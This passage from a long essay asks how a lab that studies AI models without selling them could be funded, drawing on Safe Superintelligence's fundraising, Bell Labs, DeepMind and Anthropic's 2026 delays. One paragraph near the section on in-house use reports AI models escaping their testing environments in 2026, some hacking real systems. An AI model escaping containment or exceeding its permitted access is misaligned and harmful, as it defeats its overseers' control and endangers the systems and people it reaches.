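The labs' main reply, which goes back to Altman's email, is that somebody will build this technology, so it had better be people who care about the risks. This is a serious argument because a careful company that stays out leaves the field to less careful ones. But it has also produced many competitors. OpenAI started partly as an alternative to Google. Musk left OpenAI saying that Google needed a relevant competitor and that he would build one himself. Anthropic's founders also left OpenAI, and Sutskever later left to start Safe Superintelligence. At least some of the pressure that each lab describes as external came from founders who had made much the same argument.

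Anthropic at least admits the trade-off in its essay, writing that it must avoid speeding up the release of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave the most safety-minded researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. It generally doesn't publish research that makes models more capable. The best evidence that it meant this is that it held Claude back in 2022, giving up months of possible sales before ChatGPT came out.

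Both companies also point to their legal structures. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company must balance investors' financial interests against the responsible development of AI, which leaves it free to sell access to its models. OpenAI gave up its cap on profits because it needed capital. In 2024 the company wrote that investors were willing to back it but, at the sums it now required, "need conventional equity". In a 2025 letter quoted in *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans*, Altman wrote that the capped structure had made sense when it looked as if one AGI effort might dominate.

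In September 2026 Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. The next month, Mowshowitz published a piece that interpreted the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not do most of what this would require unless its competitors do too. The company would find it hard to slow down alone for long, because it must pay the $70 billion it has agreed to spend in the coming year whether or not it has a new model to sell.

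## Why have investors backed Safe Superintelligence, which sells nothing?

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has raised about $8 billion since 2024 without releasing a model, a product or a research paper. That would cover the middle reference budget of $3 billion a year for more than two and a half years. But SSI plans to sell something eventually, and most of what its investors seem to be paying for depends on that, so its fundraising doesn't prove that investors would back a lab that never intends to sell anything.

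### What SSI promised and what it raised

Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, the month after he left OpenAI. His co-founders were Daniel Levy, another former OpenAI researcher, and Daniel Gross, who had led AI work at Apple. In their founding statement, *Superintelligence is within reach*, they promised "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", meaning an AI far more capable than people, and planned to sell nothing before it. They also wrote that they would advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, so they never intended to train models only to study them. Hetzner pointed out at the time that they hadn't explained how they would pay their bills or earn their investors a return.

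In September 2024, when SSI had ten employees, it raised $1 billion at a reported valuation of $5 billion. A Reuters report in Business Day (2024) described this as an outsize bet on exceptional talent at a time when interest in funding such companies was generally waning. One of the backers was NFDG, an investment partnership that Gross, then SSI's chief executive, ran with Nat Friedman. SSI chose an ordinary for-profit structure, unlike OpenAI's. Gross said SSI wanted investors who supported its mission, and in particular its plan to spend "a couple of years" on research before bringing its product to market.

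SSI's valuation then rose quickly. By early February 2025 SSI was in talks at $20 billion or more, according to Reuters' *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI in talks to be valued at $20 billion*. Weeks earlier, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek had shaken the market with a cheap model that rivalled the best American ones. Eleven days after the Reuters report, the figure was over $30 billion, according to Nolan's (2025) *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever’s new AI startup*. Anthropic, which had products and paying customers, was worth around $60 billion at the time. SSI closed the round in April at $32 billion, according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence raises $2B at $32B valuation*.

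| Date | Raised | Valuation | Main investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion | Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, DST Global, SV Angel, NFDG |
| April 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion | Greenoaks ($500 million), Andreessen Horowitz, Lightspeed, DST Global, Alphabet, Nvidia |
| July 2026 | $5 billion (reported) | not disclosed | Nvidia |

The three rounds add up to $8 billion, but published totals vary. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) cites the data firm PitchBook for a total of more than $7 billion. *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 智东西, treats PitchBook's $7 billion as the sum SSI had raised before Nvidia's latest investment, which would make the total about $12 billion. The $12 billion total is hard to reconcile with Sutskever's statement in late 2025 that SSI had raised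 $3 billion, because another $4 billion would have had to arrive unreported in the following eight months. The safest figure is therefore $8 billion.

Meta tried to buy SSI and hire Sutskever in 2025, but he turned down both offers, according to Hemmadi's *Meta tried to buy Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence, now hiring its CEO* (2025). Gross left on 29 June and went to Meta. In Safe Superintelligence's *Updates* (2025), Sutskever told staff and investors that he was flattered by buyers' interest but that the company would see its work through.

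A year later Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, made what Nvidia (2026) called a "substantial" investment in SSI. Neither company gave a figure, but Bloomberg and the *Financial Times* reported $5 billion. Nvidia said it had rare access to SSI's research before investing. Under the deal, SSI gets Nvidia's newest chips, and SSI expects them to increase its compute tenfold within a year. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) quotes SSI's explanation: "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling."

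In August, Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides had invested in SSI, said that the company was about to release its first model. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress toward a product. The evidence for this is thin, since the article names no investor who complained. Such pressure would make sense, though, because the "couple of years" Gross had mentioned were nearly over.

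SSI had still released nothing by mid-November 2026, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* FutureSearch estimates an 8% chance that SSI will show the public anything before the end of 2026 and a 42% chance that it will show nothing through 2028.

### How SSI expects to make money

Sutskever gave his fullest account of SSI's plans in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel published the transcript as *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. FutureSearch dates the interview to July 2026 and treats it as a new softening of SSI's position. It must be older, because Sutskever says in it that SSI has raised $3 billion, which was the total before Nvidia's $5 billion.

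Patel asked how a lab with $3 billion could compete with companies that spend far more. Sutskever replied that those companies use much of their compute to serve customers. They also need engineers and salespeople for their products, and some of their researchers work on product features. Once all that is subtracted, he said, the difference in what is left for research is much smaller.

This saving is real, and a study-only lab would make it too, but Sutskever's argument overstates how much it helps. On Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spent more on research compute in 2025 alone than SSI had raised in total. Patel made a similar objection, citing estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever answered that OpenAI's compute is spread over many projects, and that "it's a question of what you do with it."

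He also argued that researchers don't need the biggest computers to develop new ideas. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program he helped to write, was trained on two chips, and the researchers who invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used no more than 64 chips in any experiment. He accepted that building the very best system takes much more computing power. The argument helps SSI more than it would help a study-only lab, because SSI is looking for a better way to train models and can test new methods on small ones. A study-only lab would have to train a big model to find out what the model had learned.

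Sutskever said only that SSI was focusing on research for now and that the answer to how it would earn revenue "will reveal itself". He thought there would be many possible answers. OpenAI had said much the same in 2019.

He had also become less committed to SSI's founding promise to go straight to superintelligence. Asked whether that was still the plan, he said "Maybe." Staying out of the market spares a lab what he called the rat race, but he gave two reasons SSI might change course. Building superintelligence might take a long time, and he had come to think that people need to see powerful AI in use before they can understand it. Even under the original plan, he said, SSI would release its system gradually, and the system would keep learning from its work.

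Safe Superintelligence's founder thinks releasing models is useful for safety as well as for revenue, and a lab that only studied its models would have to disagree with him about both.

### Other labs that raised money before they had a product

SSI has gone unusually long without a product, but OpenAI also raised money in 2019 before it had one.

Thinking Machines Lab is a closer match in time to Safe Superintelligence. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, co-founded it in 2025. That July it raised $2 billion at a $10 billion valuation from investors including Andreessen Horowitz, Nvidia and AMD, according to the finance site Parameter. Nvidia invested again in March 2026 and said the lab would deploy at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch estimates that a data centre of that size costs about $38 billion. In July 2026 Thinking Machines released its first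 model trained on Nvidia hardware, according to *前OpenAI首席科学家获英伟达"重仓"，安全超级智能迎来算力飞跃*, by the Chinese financial journalist 卜.

Investors already knew the track records of all three labs' founders. Reuters attributed investors' interest in SSI to Sutskever's reputation and his promise of a new approach, about which he had revealed almost nothing. At OpenAI he had been an early believer in making models bigger, and he started the team behind its models that reason at length before answering. Perhaps only a few dozen people could raise billions without a product, and a study-only lab would have to recruit one of them.

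OpenAI and Thinking Machines each had a product for customers within about a year or two of taking investors' money. SSI has gone longer without one, but it has told its investors from the start that a product will come.

### What $32 billion buys

An investor who buys a share of SSI at a $32 billion valuation may hope to profit in several ways. The most obvious is the small chance that the company becomes worth far more.

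It is possible to work out how enormous. Nobody has published the return that SSI's investors want, so suppose they want 25% a year, which is high because the risk is high, and expect to wait five years. The company then has to be worth, on average over all the ways things could turn out:

*$32 billion × 1.25⁵ ≈ $98 billion*

Most of those outcomes are probably failures. If SSI has a one-in-ten chance of success, and the shares are worth nothing otherwise, then a success has to make up for nine failures:

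*$98 billion ÷ 0.1 ≈ $980 billion*

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). SSI's investors need it to become about three-quarters as valuable as that. This sounds less absurd now than it would have in April 2025, when Anthropic was worth around $60 billion.

The value SSI would need to reach depends heavily on its odds of success and how long success takes. Sutskever told Patel that it would take 5 to 20 years to build an AI that learns as well as a person does. The table shows what a successful SSI would have to be worth for its April 2025 investors to average a 25% annual return.

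| Chance of success | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | $490 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| 1 in 10 | $980 billion | $3 trillion |
| 1 in 20 | $2 trillion | $6 trillion |

These figures also leave out dilution. Each time SSI sells new shares to raise money, the existing shareholders own a smaller part of the company. If the April 2025 investors end up with 70% of the stake they bought, the $980 billion becomes $1.4 trillion.

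But investors don't necessarily need SSI to succeed, because they may be able to sell their shares to someone else first. The investors who bought in at $5 billion saw the price rise about sixfold in seven months, and SSI hadn't released anything in between. Any of them who found a buyer at the new price did very well without superintelligence. This only works for as long as the next buyer is willing to pay more. FutureSearch's median forecast is that SSI's last reported valuation will still be $32 billion at the end of 2027, by which time an investor who wants 25% a year would need it to be about $58 billion. (About half of FutureSearch's probability is on exactly $32 billion, partly because SSI may simply not publish a new figure.)

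The team is also worth something. The first investors valued the company at $5 billion when it had ten employees, or $500 million per person. That price included hopes for their research, but a company that has hired well can usually be sold for its staff, and big AI companies pay heavily for such people. Sutskever told Patel that Meta's offer arrived while SSI was raising money at $32 billion, and that Gross got a lot of "near-term liquidity", or ready cash, by leaving.

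A possible sale makes the bet much safer. Suppose SSI fails nine times out of ten, but Meta or another buyer would still pay $32 billion for it in those cases. The failures then contribute about $29 billion to the $98 billion average, so a success has to be worth only about $690 billion. $32 billion is an optimistic price for a failed lab, but even a much lower one would help.

### Why Nvidia might accept worse odds

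Nvidia has another reason to invest, because SSI buys chips. Globes expects SSI to repay Nvidia's investment by buying its processors. If SSI spent the whole $5 billion on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia kept 60 cents of each dollar after the cost of making them (a guess, for illustration), Nvidia would get $3 billion back as profit, and the net cost of its stake would be $2 billion. If Nvidia invested at the same $32 billion valuation as the earlier investors and hoped for the same return, it would then need a successful SSI to be worth about $390 billion instead of $980 billion.

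This is a gain for Nvidia only if SSI would otherwise have bought from another supplier and Nvidia couldn't have sold the same chips to another customer. SSI probably would have bought elsewhere, since it had relied mainly on Google's chips. The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* describes the deal as helping Nvidia fend off Google as a rival supplier.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, had done something similar in April 2025. It invested in SSI in the same week that its cloud business announced a deal to sell SSI its chips, according to Reuters' *Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*. Amazon and Microsoft have also invested in AI companies that are their big customers.

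Money from suppliers is the only part of SSI's funding that might partly carry over to a study-only lab. A chip maker earns the same profit on a chip whether the lab uses it to build a chatbot or only to study a model. The sums are also large. FutureSearch's median forecast is that SSI will have 0.29 gigawatts of compute in 2028, which would be worth about $2.5 billion a year at Epoch's data-centre costs. That is somewhat more than the $2 billion for compute in the middle reference budget.

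But a supplier that gets back $3 billion of every $5 billion it invests still loses $2 billion unless its shares turn out to be worth something. The investment is in effect a discount, and somebody else has to pay the rest. Labs that sell access to their models also tend to be better long-term customers, because they need more chips as they gain users. A study-only lab might buy a lot of chips once and then spend three years examining one model.

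### If the lab promises never to sell

The same calculation applies to a study-only lab, but success would have a different value because the lab would have only its discoveries to sell. SSI's investors can hope that a successful SSI will be worth $980 billion because companies worldwide would pay to use a superintelligence.

Suppose a study-only lab has a one-in-ten chance of making discoveries that would be worth $10 billion in five years, so its expected value then is $1 billion. An investor who wants 25% a year would pay about $330 million for the whole company today. That would cover roughly one year of the smallest reference budget, and the lab would have no shares left to sell.

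Suppose the lab sells a fifth of itself to raise $3 billion for its first year on the middle budget. Investors would have to value it at $15 billion, and at the same odds they would need it to be worth about $460 billion if it succeeded. The lab would then need more money for its second year.

The promise also undermines the other ways for investors to make money. They can't count on selling their shares at a higher price, because new buyers have usually invested in the hope of a future product. Meta could still want the staff. It could also want the trained model and might pay a lot for it, but it would buy the model to use it. Such a sale would repay the investors, but it would end the lab.

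A lab would therefore find it easier to raise money with a vague promise not to sell its models than with a firm one. Investors might well fund a lab that says it has no plans to sell its models if they think it will change its mind once the models are good enough. SSI has already moved some way in that direction. It first planned to release a single product and nothing before it, but its later answer was "Maybe". So if ordinary investors did offer a study-only lab billions of dollars, it could be because they didn't believe it would stay study-only.

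Some investors might accept a poor return because they care about safety. Gross said SSI wanted investors who understood and respected its mission, and a few of them may have paid more than they would have for an ordinary start-up. But that mission included bringing a product to market. Someone who knowingly pays $3 billion for shares worth $300 million is giving away $2.7 billion, which makes them more a donor than an investor.

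### The fall in AI shares

Even labs that plan to sell products depend on investors' optimism about AI, which fell noticeably in the autumn of 2026. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy with technology companies, dropped 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) links to a headline that puts the loss for companies in the Nasdaq 100 at about $1.8 trillion. Investors were worried about how AI companies would finance their spending, whether it would pay off, and whether the results of the American midterm elections would slow the building of data centres, according to Reuters (*Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, 2026). Chip shares did worse, with an index of them losing a quarter of its value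 over October and November (24/7 Wall St., *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, 2026).

Anthropic's record share sale went ahead two weeks after the November drop, though Hashim and colleagues wrote that it failed to calm the market. The shares fell below the offer price within a week. By 4 December they were about 45% above it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). So investors still had plenty of money for a company with Anthropic's sales.

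It's harder to tell how the fall affected SSI, because its shares don't trade on an exchange and nobody has published a new valuation since April 2025. The sum above gives some idea. SSI's price depends on what a successful AI company might be worth, and Anthropic is the best available guide to that. If Anthropic's $1.3 trillion valuation fell by a quarter, as the chip index did, it would be about $980 billion. SSI would then have to become as valuable as Anthropic, instead of three-quarters as valuable, to give its April 2025 investors the same return.

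Nvidia, SSI's largest backer, may also be changing. Jensen Huang, its chief executive when it invested, praised Sutskever's work in the announcement, but by 19 November the company was looking for a new chief executive, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #195*. His successor may or may not be as keen on SSI. A lab that depends on investors' money can lose it because of an election, a fall in chip shares or a new chief executive at a supplier, even though these have little to do with its research.

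A company with customers can cut its costs and live on its sales until investors come back. SSI can't do that, but it raised most of its money before the market fell. A study-only lab would also be wise to raise all the money for a project at the start. Training one model and studying it for three years would cost $5.6 billion, roughly what Nvidia is reported to have put into SSI in a single investment. If a slump made chips cheaper to rent, a lab that already had its money would benefit.

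## Could a profitable company pay for models it never releases?

A lab with a rich parent company wouldn't have to win over new investors every year or two, because the parent would pay for it out of another business. AT&T, the old American telephone monopoly, funded Bell Labs this way on a huge scale, and Google did it with the AI lab DeepMind. Both companies were generous for years, but expected more in return once their main business faced serious competition.

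### How telephone customers paid for Bell Labs

AT&T and its subsidiaries, together called the Bell System, ran most of the American telephone network. Their research arm, Bell Labs, dates from 1925, and its inventions include the transistor, the laser and the solar cell. A levy on the revenue of most of the local telephone companies funded the research, according to the National Research Council's *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (2006). State regulators approved the levy and generally let a telephone monopoly charge enough to cover its approved costs, so callers paid for the research through their bills.

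In the early 1980s Bell Labs had about 25,000 staff and a budget of $2 billion a year, or roughly $7 billion in recent money, according to WSJ's *What Legendary RD Organization Bell Labs Can Teach Us About Innovation* (2026). The Bell System's 1983 revenue was $69.4 billion, according to Gilroy's *The American Telephone and Telegraph Company Divestiture* (1984), so the lab's budget was about 3% of revenue.

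The $7 billion is more than twice the middle reference budget, but most of the staff were developing equipment for the telephone network. The National Research Council cites a count of about 1,200 researchers at the Bell companies in 1981, roughly one for every twenty people at the lab. If each researcher cost as much as the average employee, the research cost about $340 million a year in recent money, though researchers with expensive equipment probably cost more. So the lab may have spent not much more on open-ended research than the smallest reference budget, $0.3 billion.

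### The patents AT&T had to give away

In 1949 the US government sued to break up the Bell System. The January 1956 settlement left the company whole but required it to license its existing patents for free. A few large firms, including RCA and General Electric, didn't get the free licences, according to the mailing-list post *Background on Bell Labs and impact on patents*. The settlement also barred the Bell System from every industry except telecommunications.

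Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) report in *How antitrust enforcement can spur innovation* that the 1956 consent decree against the Bell System covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all unexpired American patents. Other companies' patents cited the Bell patents 17% more often over the next five years. Young and small companies and individual inventors accounted for more than two-thirds of the increase. Almost none of it was in telecommunications, where the Bell System still controlled the market.

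Outside telephony, AT&T was in a position much like that of a company that owns a study-only lab. It paid for discoveries it could not turn into products, and 58% of its patents were mainly useful in those other industries. It still went on paying for basic research for nearly three more decades, partly because of the levy and partly because the settlement had closed those markets to it, so it gave up no income by staying out of them. A company that could sell its AI model would give up income by not releasing it.

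### Why the money stopped

The government sued AT&T again in 1974. Gilroy explains that it wanted to stop the company from using its monopoly revenue to subsidise advanced services in competitive markets. A study-only lab would need an uncomfortably similar arrangement, though a lab that sold nothing would probably be harder to object to.

The break-up took effect on 1 January 1984. AT&T kept its long-distance business, its factories and most of Bell Labs, but lost the local telephone companies and the levy on their revenue. It could still draw on its own revenue, but it now had to compete for long-distance calls with companies such as MCI and Sprint.

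The number of researchers at the former Bell companies rose to about 1,920 in 1997, then fell to 1,570 by 2001, according to the National Research Council. The time the company could wait for a return had shrunk before the number of researchers fell. *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money* (Butler, 2010) reports that an AT&T product lasted about 20 years on average in the 1950s, and about six months by 1996. The physicist Dick Slusher, who spent 41 years at Bell Labs, recalled that for 30 of them the criterion was "Do good physics", and that afterwards managers wanted to see if he could help the company. *The bell tolls for Bell Labs* (Physics Today, 2008), which quotes him, reported that only a few scientists there were still doing basic physics.

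A former Bell Labs scientist argues in Physics Today's *Is legendary Bell Labs the US's gold standard for innovation* that building a place like Bell Labs is almost impossible today, because the companies that pay for research labs have to show a profit. Google's treatment of DeepMind is a partial counterexample.

### Google's nine years of patience with DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI lab with almost no revenue, in 2014. DeepMind's UK accounts show losses of £470 million in 2018 and £477 million in 2019, or about $600 million a year. In 2019 its parent group, Alphabet, also forgave a £1.1 billion debt. A budget of $600 million would pay for the smallest reference budget twice over, but for only a fifth of the middle one.

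DeepMind reported a profit of about £44 million in 2020, but its revenue came from other Alphabet companies. The profit depended on what one part of the group agreed to pay another, so it is weak evidence of whether DeepMind had become a good business.

DeepMind's leaders spent years seeking more independence from Google, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021. They wanted a legal structure like a non-profit's, partly because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks without agreeing. DeepMind had no independent source of money, so it seems to have had little to bargain with.

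Then ChatGPT threatened Google's search business. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI team, Google Brain, and the combined lab built Gemini, the model Google now sells. Google had waited about nine years, a long time for a technology company. Even during those years it wasn't paying for a lab only to study AI, since DeepMind's systems did useful work, such as reducing the energy used to cool Google's data centres.

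In 2019, DeepMind's loss was about 0.4% of Alphabet's $162 billion revenue. Lucent, the equipment maker that took over most of Bell Labs in the 1990s, spent about 1% of its revenue on the labs. The table shows how much revenue a parent company would need to fund a study-only lab with either share.

| Reference budget | All of Bell Labs, early 1980s (3%) | Lucent's Bell Labs (1%) | DeepMind's loss, 2019 (0.4%) |
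|---|---|---|---|
| $0.3 billion | $10 billion | $30 billion | $75 billion |
| $3 billion | $100 billion | $300 billion | $750 billion |
| $30 billion | $1 trillion | $3 trillion | $7.5 trillion |

Hundreds of companies take in $10 billion a year, but only a handful take in $300 billion. Probably no company has reached the $1 trillion that the largest budget needs even at the highest rate. The 3% column also understates the revenue a company would need, because most of the spending behind that rate went on developing equipment that AT&T used. Alphabet, with revenue of just over $400 billion in 2025, would spend about $1.6 billion at its old DeepMind rate, roughly half the middle budget.

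### Anthropic keeps new models back

The leading labs already have models that the public can't use. In November 2026 Anthropic made several decisions that at first look a little like a move towards studying models without selling them. Amodei announced them in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which argues that AI developers must slow down enough to handle this period safely.

Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no particular incident had prompted the delay. The delay could be longer if progress by January is unsatisfactory. Separately, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, which detect attempts to use a model for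 harm. It had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing. Amodei called these "costly delays to both commercial release and internal deployment" (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic kept selling its existing models during the delay, including two it had released on 9 November. It also continued smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up some of the lost time.

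Forecasters expect the training delay to change very little. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that it will delay dangerous capabilities by two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making models more capable. Lifland expects this to matter more, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if companies did it for every new model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's forecasting model and estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

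These numbers come from a model of how AI speeds up AI research, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain. They help explain why Anthropic could afford the decisions, since a company that keeps its customers and most of its research loses little by waiting. Its investors didn't seem to mind either, as the shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). That is weak evidence of how investors would react to a permanent ban on selling, because it was one morning's trading and the company still planned to sell the models.

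### What a parent would give up

For a company that already sells AI, the cost of a study-only model includes the sales it could have made:

*yearly cost to the parent = training and study + profit given up − value of what it learns*

At its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, $17 billion, a company like Anthropic would bring in $68 billion a year. If a new model would raise sales by a tenth, which seems modest for a company growing so fast, keeping it off the market for a year would cost $6.8 billion in revenue. If running the model for customers would have cost 40% of that, the company would give up about $4.1 billion in profit. It would also spend the middle budget of $3 billion, so what it learned would have to be worth about $7 billion a year for it to break even.

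On the same assumptions, a six-week delay would cost about $0.5 billion in profit. Anthropic could afford that, though its profits are thin. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic had been profitable for two quarters in a row. The company then made an operating loss in the third quarter.

A model also loses value while it is unreleased. Anthropic released new models in September, October and November 2026, and its rivals released theirs about as often. A company that studied a model for a year before selling it would be selling an old model, so it couldn't easily recover the money it spent.

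A parent company with no AI business, such as an oil company or a bank, would give up less by not releasing a model, since it has no customers waiting for it. But it would also get little from the research or from a reputation for caution. Interpretability could help Anthropic make better and safer products, and a reputation for caution helps it hire. Amodei writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice.

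### When the parent's own staff want to use the model

Any parent company would notice that its own engineers could be using this very capable but unused model. Suppose it employs 20,000 engineers at $300,000 each, or $6 billion a year. If the model let them do 50% more work, the gain would be worth $3 billion a year, enough to pay the whole middle budget. The gain would be much smaller if the company could buy access to a rival's model that was nearly as good. But a company that had spent billions to match the frontier might find it hard to justify paying a competitor.

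Once the lab's engineers use the model to write code, the lab is no longer only studying it. Even if outsiders can't buy access, the model is acting. In the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic got out of their testing environments. Johnson reports that models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies did too, and that some of the escaped models hacked into real systems. Amodei's proposals would require companies to assess a new frontier model's risks before using it internally, as well as before selling it.

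Anthropic's 14-day wait is the closest thing to a study-only period at a leading lab. But the wait applies only to using the model for research on making models more capable, so staff can use it for other work from the first day.

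## Could the lab sell discoveries instead of access to its models?

A company that funds a study-only lab benefits only if what the lab learns is worth more than the lab costs. The lab could also try to collect that value itself by selling its discoveries. A new target for a cancer drug or the recipe for a better alloy might be worth a lot, and selling one wouldn't break the lab's promise, because the model would stay unreleased. But information is hard to sell, and the discoveries researchers have made so far by inspecting models would cover little of the lab's costs.

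### Why knowledge is hard to sell

Suppose the lab learns from its model that a particular protein drives a disease, and offers the finding to a drug company for $50 million. If the lab names the protein, the company can start work immediately and has no reason to pay. If the lab won't name it, the company has to spend $50 million on a finding that might be wrong or that it might already have.

The economist Kenneth Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, described a "fundamental paradox" in selling information. Buyers don't know what it is worth until they have it, and by then they have got it for nothing. Arrow also pointed out that a buyer can copy the information at almost no cost, so the first customer can undercut the seller. The owner could keep the information secret and profit from it alone, but may not be the one who can make the most of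 it. For example, a lab full of interpretability researchers would not be best placed to use a discovery about cancer.

Arrow suggested that buyers who can't inspect information before buying it may judge its value by what similar information has been worth in the past. This is bad for a study-only lab, because there is hardly any record of anyone selling a discovery found by studying a model.

The lab could partly get around the paradox in three ways. It could ask the buyer to sign a confidentiality agreement first, though staff who change jobs take what they know with them. It could also prove that it knows something without revealing what. For example, a lab that had found a sign of disease in blood could sort a buyer's unlabelled samples into sick and healthy, and name its price if it got them right. A third, more aggressive option is to reveal the discovery to one company and threaten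 to tell its competitors unless it pays, but this would conflict with a reputation for responsibility.

### What a patent covers

A patent lets its owner publish an idea and still charge anyone who uses it. But American courts don't allow patents on laws of nature, natural phenomena or abstract ideas, so a lab couldn't patent a theorem, and it would find it hard to patent the discovery that a substance in the blood is associated with a disease. In *Mayo v. Prometheus* (2012), the Supreme Court threw out a patent on adjusting a drug's dose according to the level of its by-products in the patient's blood, because the link between that level and the right dose was a law of nature.

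The inventor also has to be a person. The US patent office's current rules are in *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), which replaced stricter guidance from the year before. The office regards AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment, and tells examiners to reject any application that lists an AI system as an inventor. A person must have had in mind "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention".

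Microscope AI fits this rule quite well, since its purpose is for people to understand what the model knows. But this gives it only a small advantage over ordinary labs. Mondaq's legal commentary *USPTO Issues Superseding Guidance on Inventorship for AI-Assisted Inventions* says a person may now be able to meet the rule by picking out a valuable AI result and pursuing it.

A harder problem for a study-only lab is that a general goal or a research plan doesn't count as an invention. A lab that learned which protein a drug should attack would have a very good research plan, but it would still have to find a molecule that attacks the protein before it could patent a drug. That work takes chemists and laboratories that none of the reference budgets include.

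Even a good patent doesn't let a discoverer charge for every use of a discovery. In Arrow's example, elaborate tests show that a metal resists high heat. The discoverer might manage to charge everyone who uses the metal for that purpose, but another inventor can take the hint and test chemically similar metals without paying.

### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) is the most careful attempt to extract new knowledge from a model and teach it to people. When AlphaZero considers a chess position, the activity inside its network is a long list of numbers. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists. They collected positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one noticeably stronger, disagreed about the best move, then searched for the simplest direction that distinguished the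 lines of play AlphaZero preferred from those it rejected.

This produced many candidates, which the researchers filtered in two steps. They first tested whether each concept could be taught, by training an earlier version of AlphaZero that didn't know the concept on a few examples and checking whether it improved on new ones. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then tested for novelty, keeping only concepts that were easier to describe with patterns from AlphaZero's own games than with patterns from human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 2 in every 100 of the original candidates.

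Four grandmasters then tried to learn some of the remaining concepts. They solved puzzles, studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

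All four players improved, and they described some of the ideas as new or unnatural. In one case AlphaZero's plan included giving up its queen for a lasting advantage in position, which goes against what chess players learn. But the numbers are small. The percentages fit 12 puzzles per stage for the first three players and 16 for the fourth, so the fourth player's gain was a single puzzle. The players' combined score rose from 13 out of 52 to 24. The study had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's calculations, so some of the gain could have come from getting used to this kind of puzzle.

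I doubt there is a large market for this. Chess players would pay something for better training, but the concepts spread as soon as anyone plays them in public.

### A sign of Alzheimer's in the blood

A study of Alzheimer's disease came closer to something a customer would buy. Prima Mente, a company working on early detection, trained a model called Pleiades on human DNA and the chemical tags that cells attach to it. Blood contains loose fragments of DNA from dead cells, and Pleiades could use them to pick out Alzheimer's patients about as well as leading protein tests. But Prima Mente couldn't tell which of a huge number of possible signals the model relied on.

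Goodfire, an interpretability company, examined Pleiades and published the results in *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*. (A biomarker is a measurable sign of disease.) Its researchers sorted the model's internal activity into features and traced which ones drove its diagnosis. Nine features had most of the influence, and all nine tracked the length of the DNA fragments. This was surprising because earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to the chemical tags, not to fragment length.

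The researchers then built a simple formula that doesn't need Pleiades. It uses 11 measurements of fragment length, which they chose from 2,478 candidates using data from 81 people, about half of them with Alzheimer's. They tested it on 25 people from a separate study. The score is the chance that the formula ranks a random person with Alzheimer's above a random person without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

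| Signals used | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Chemical tags | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
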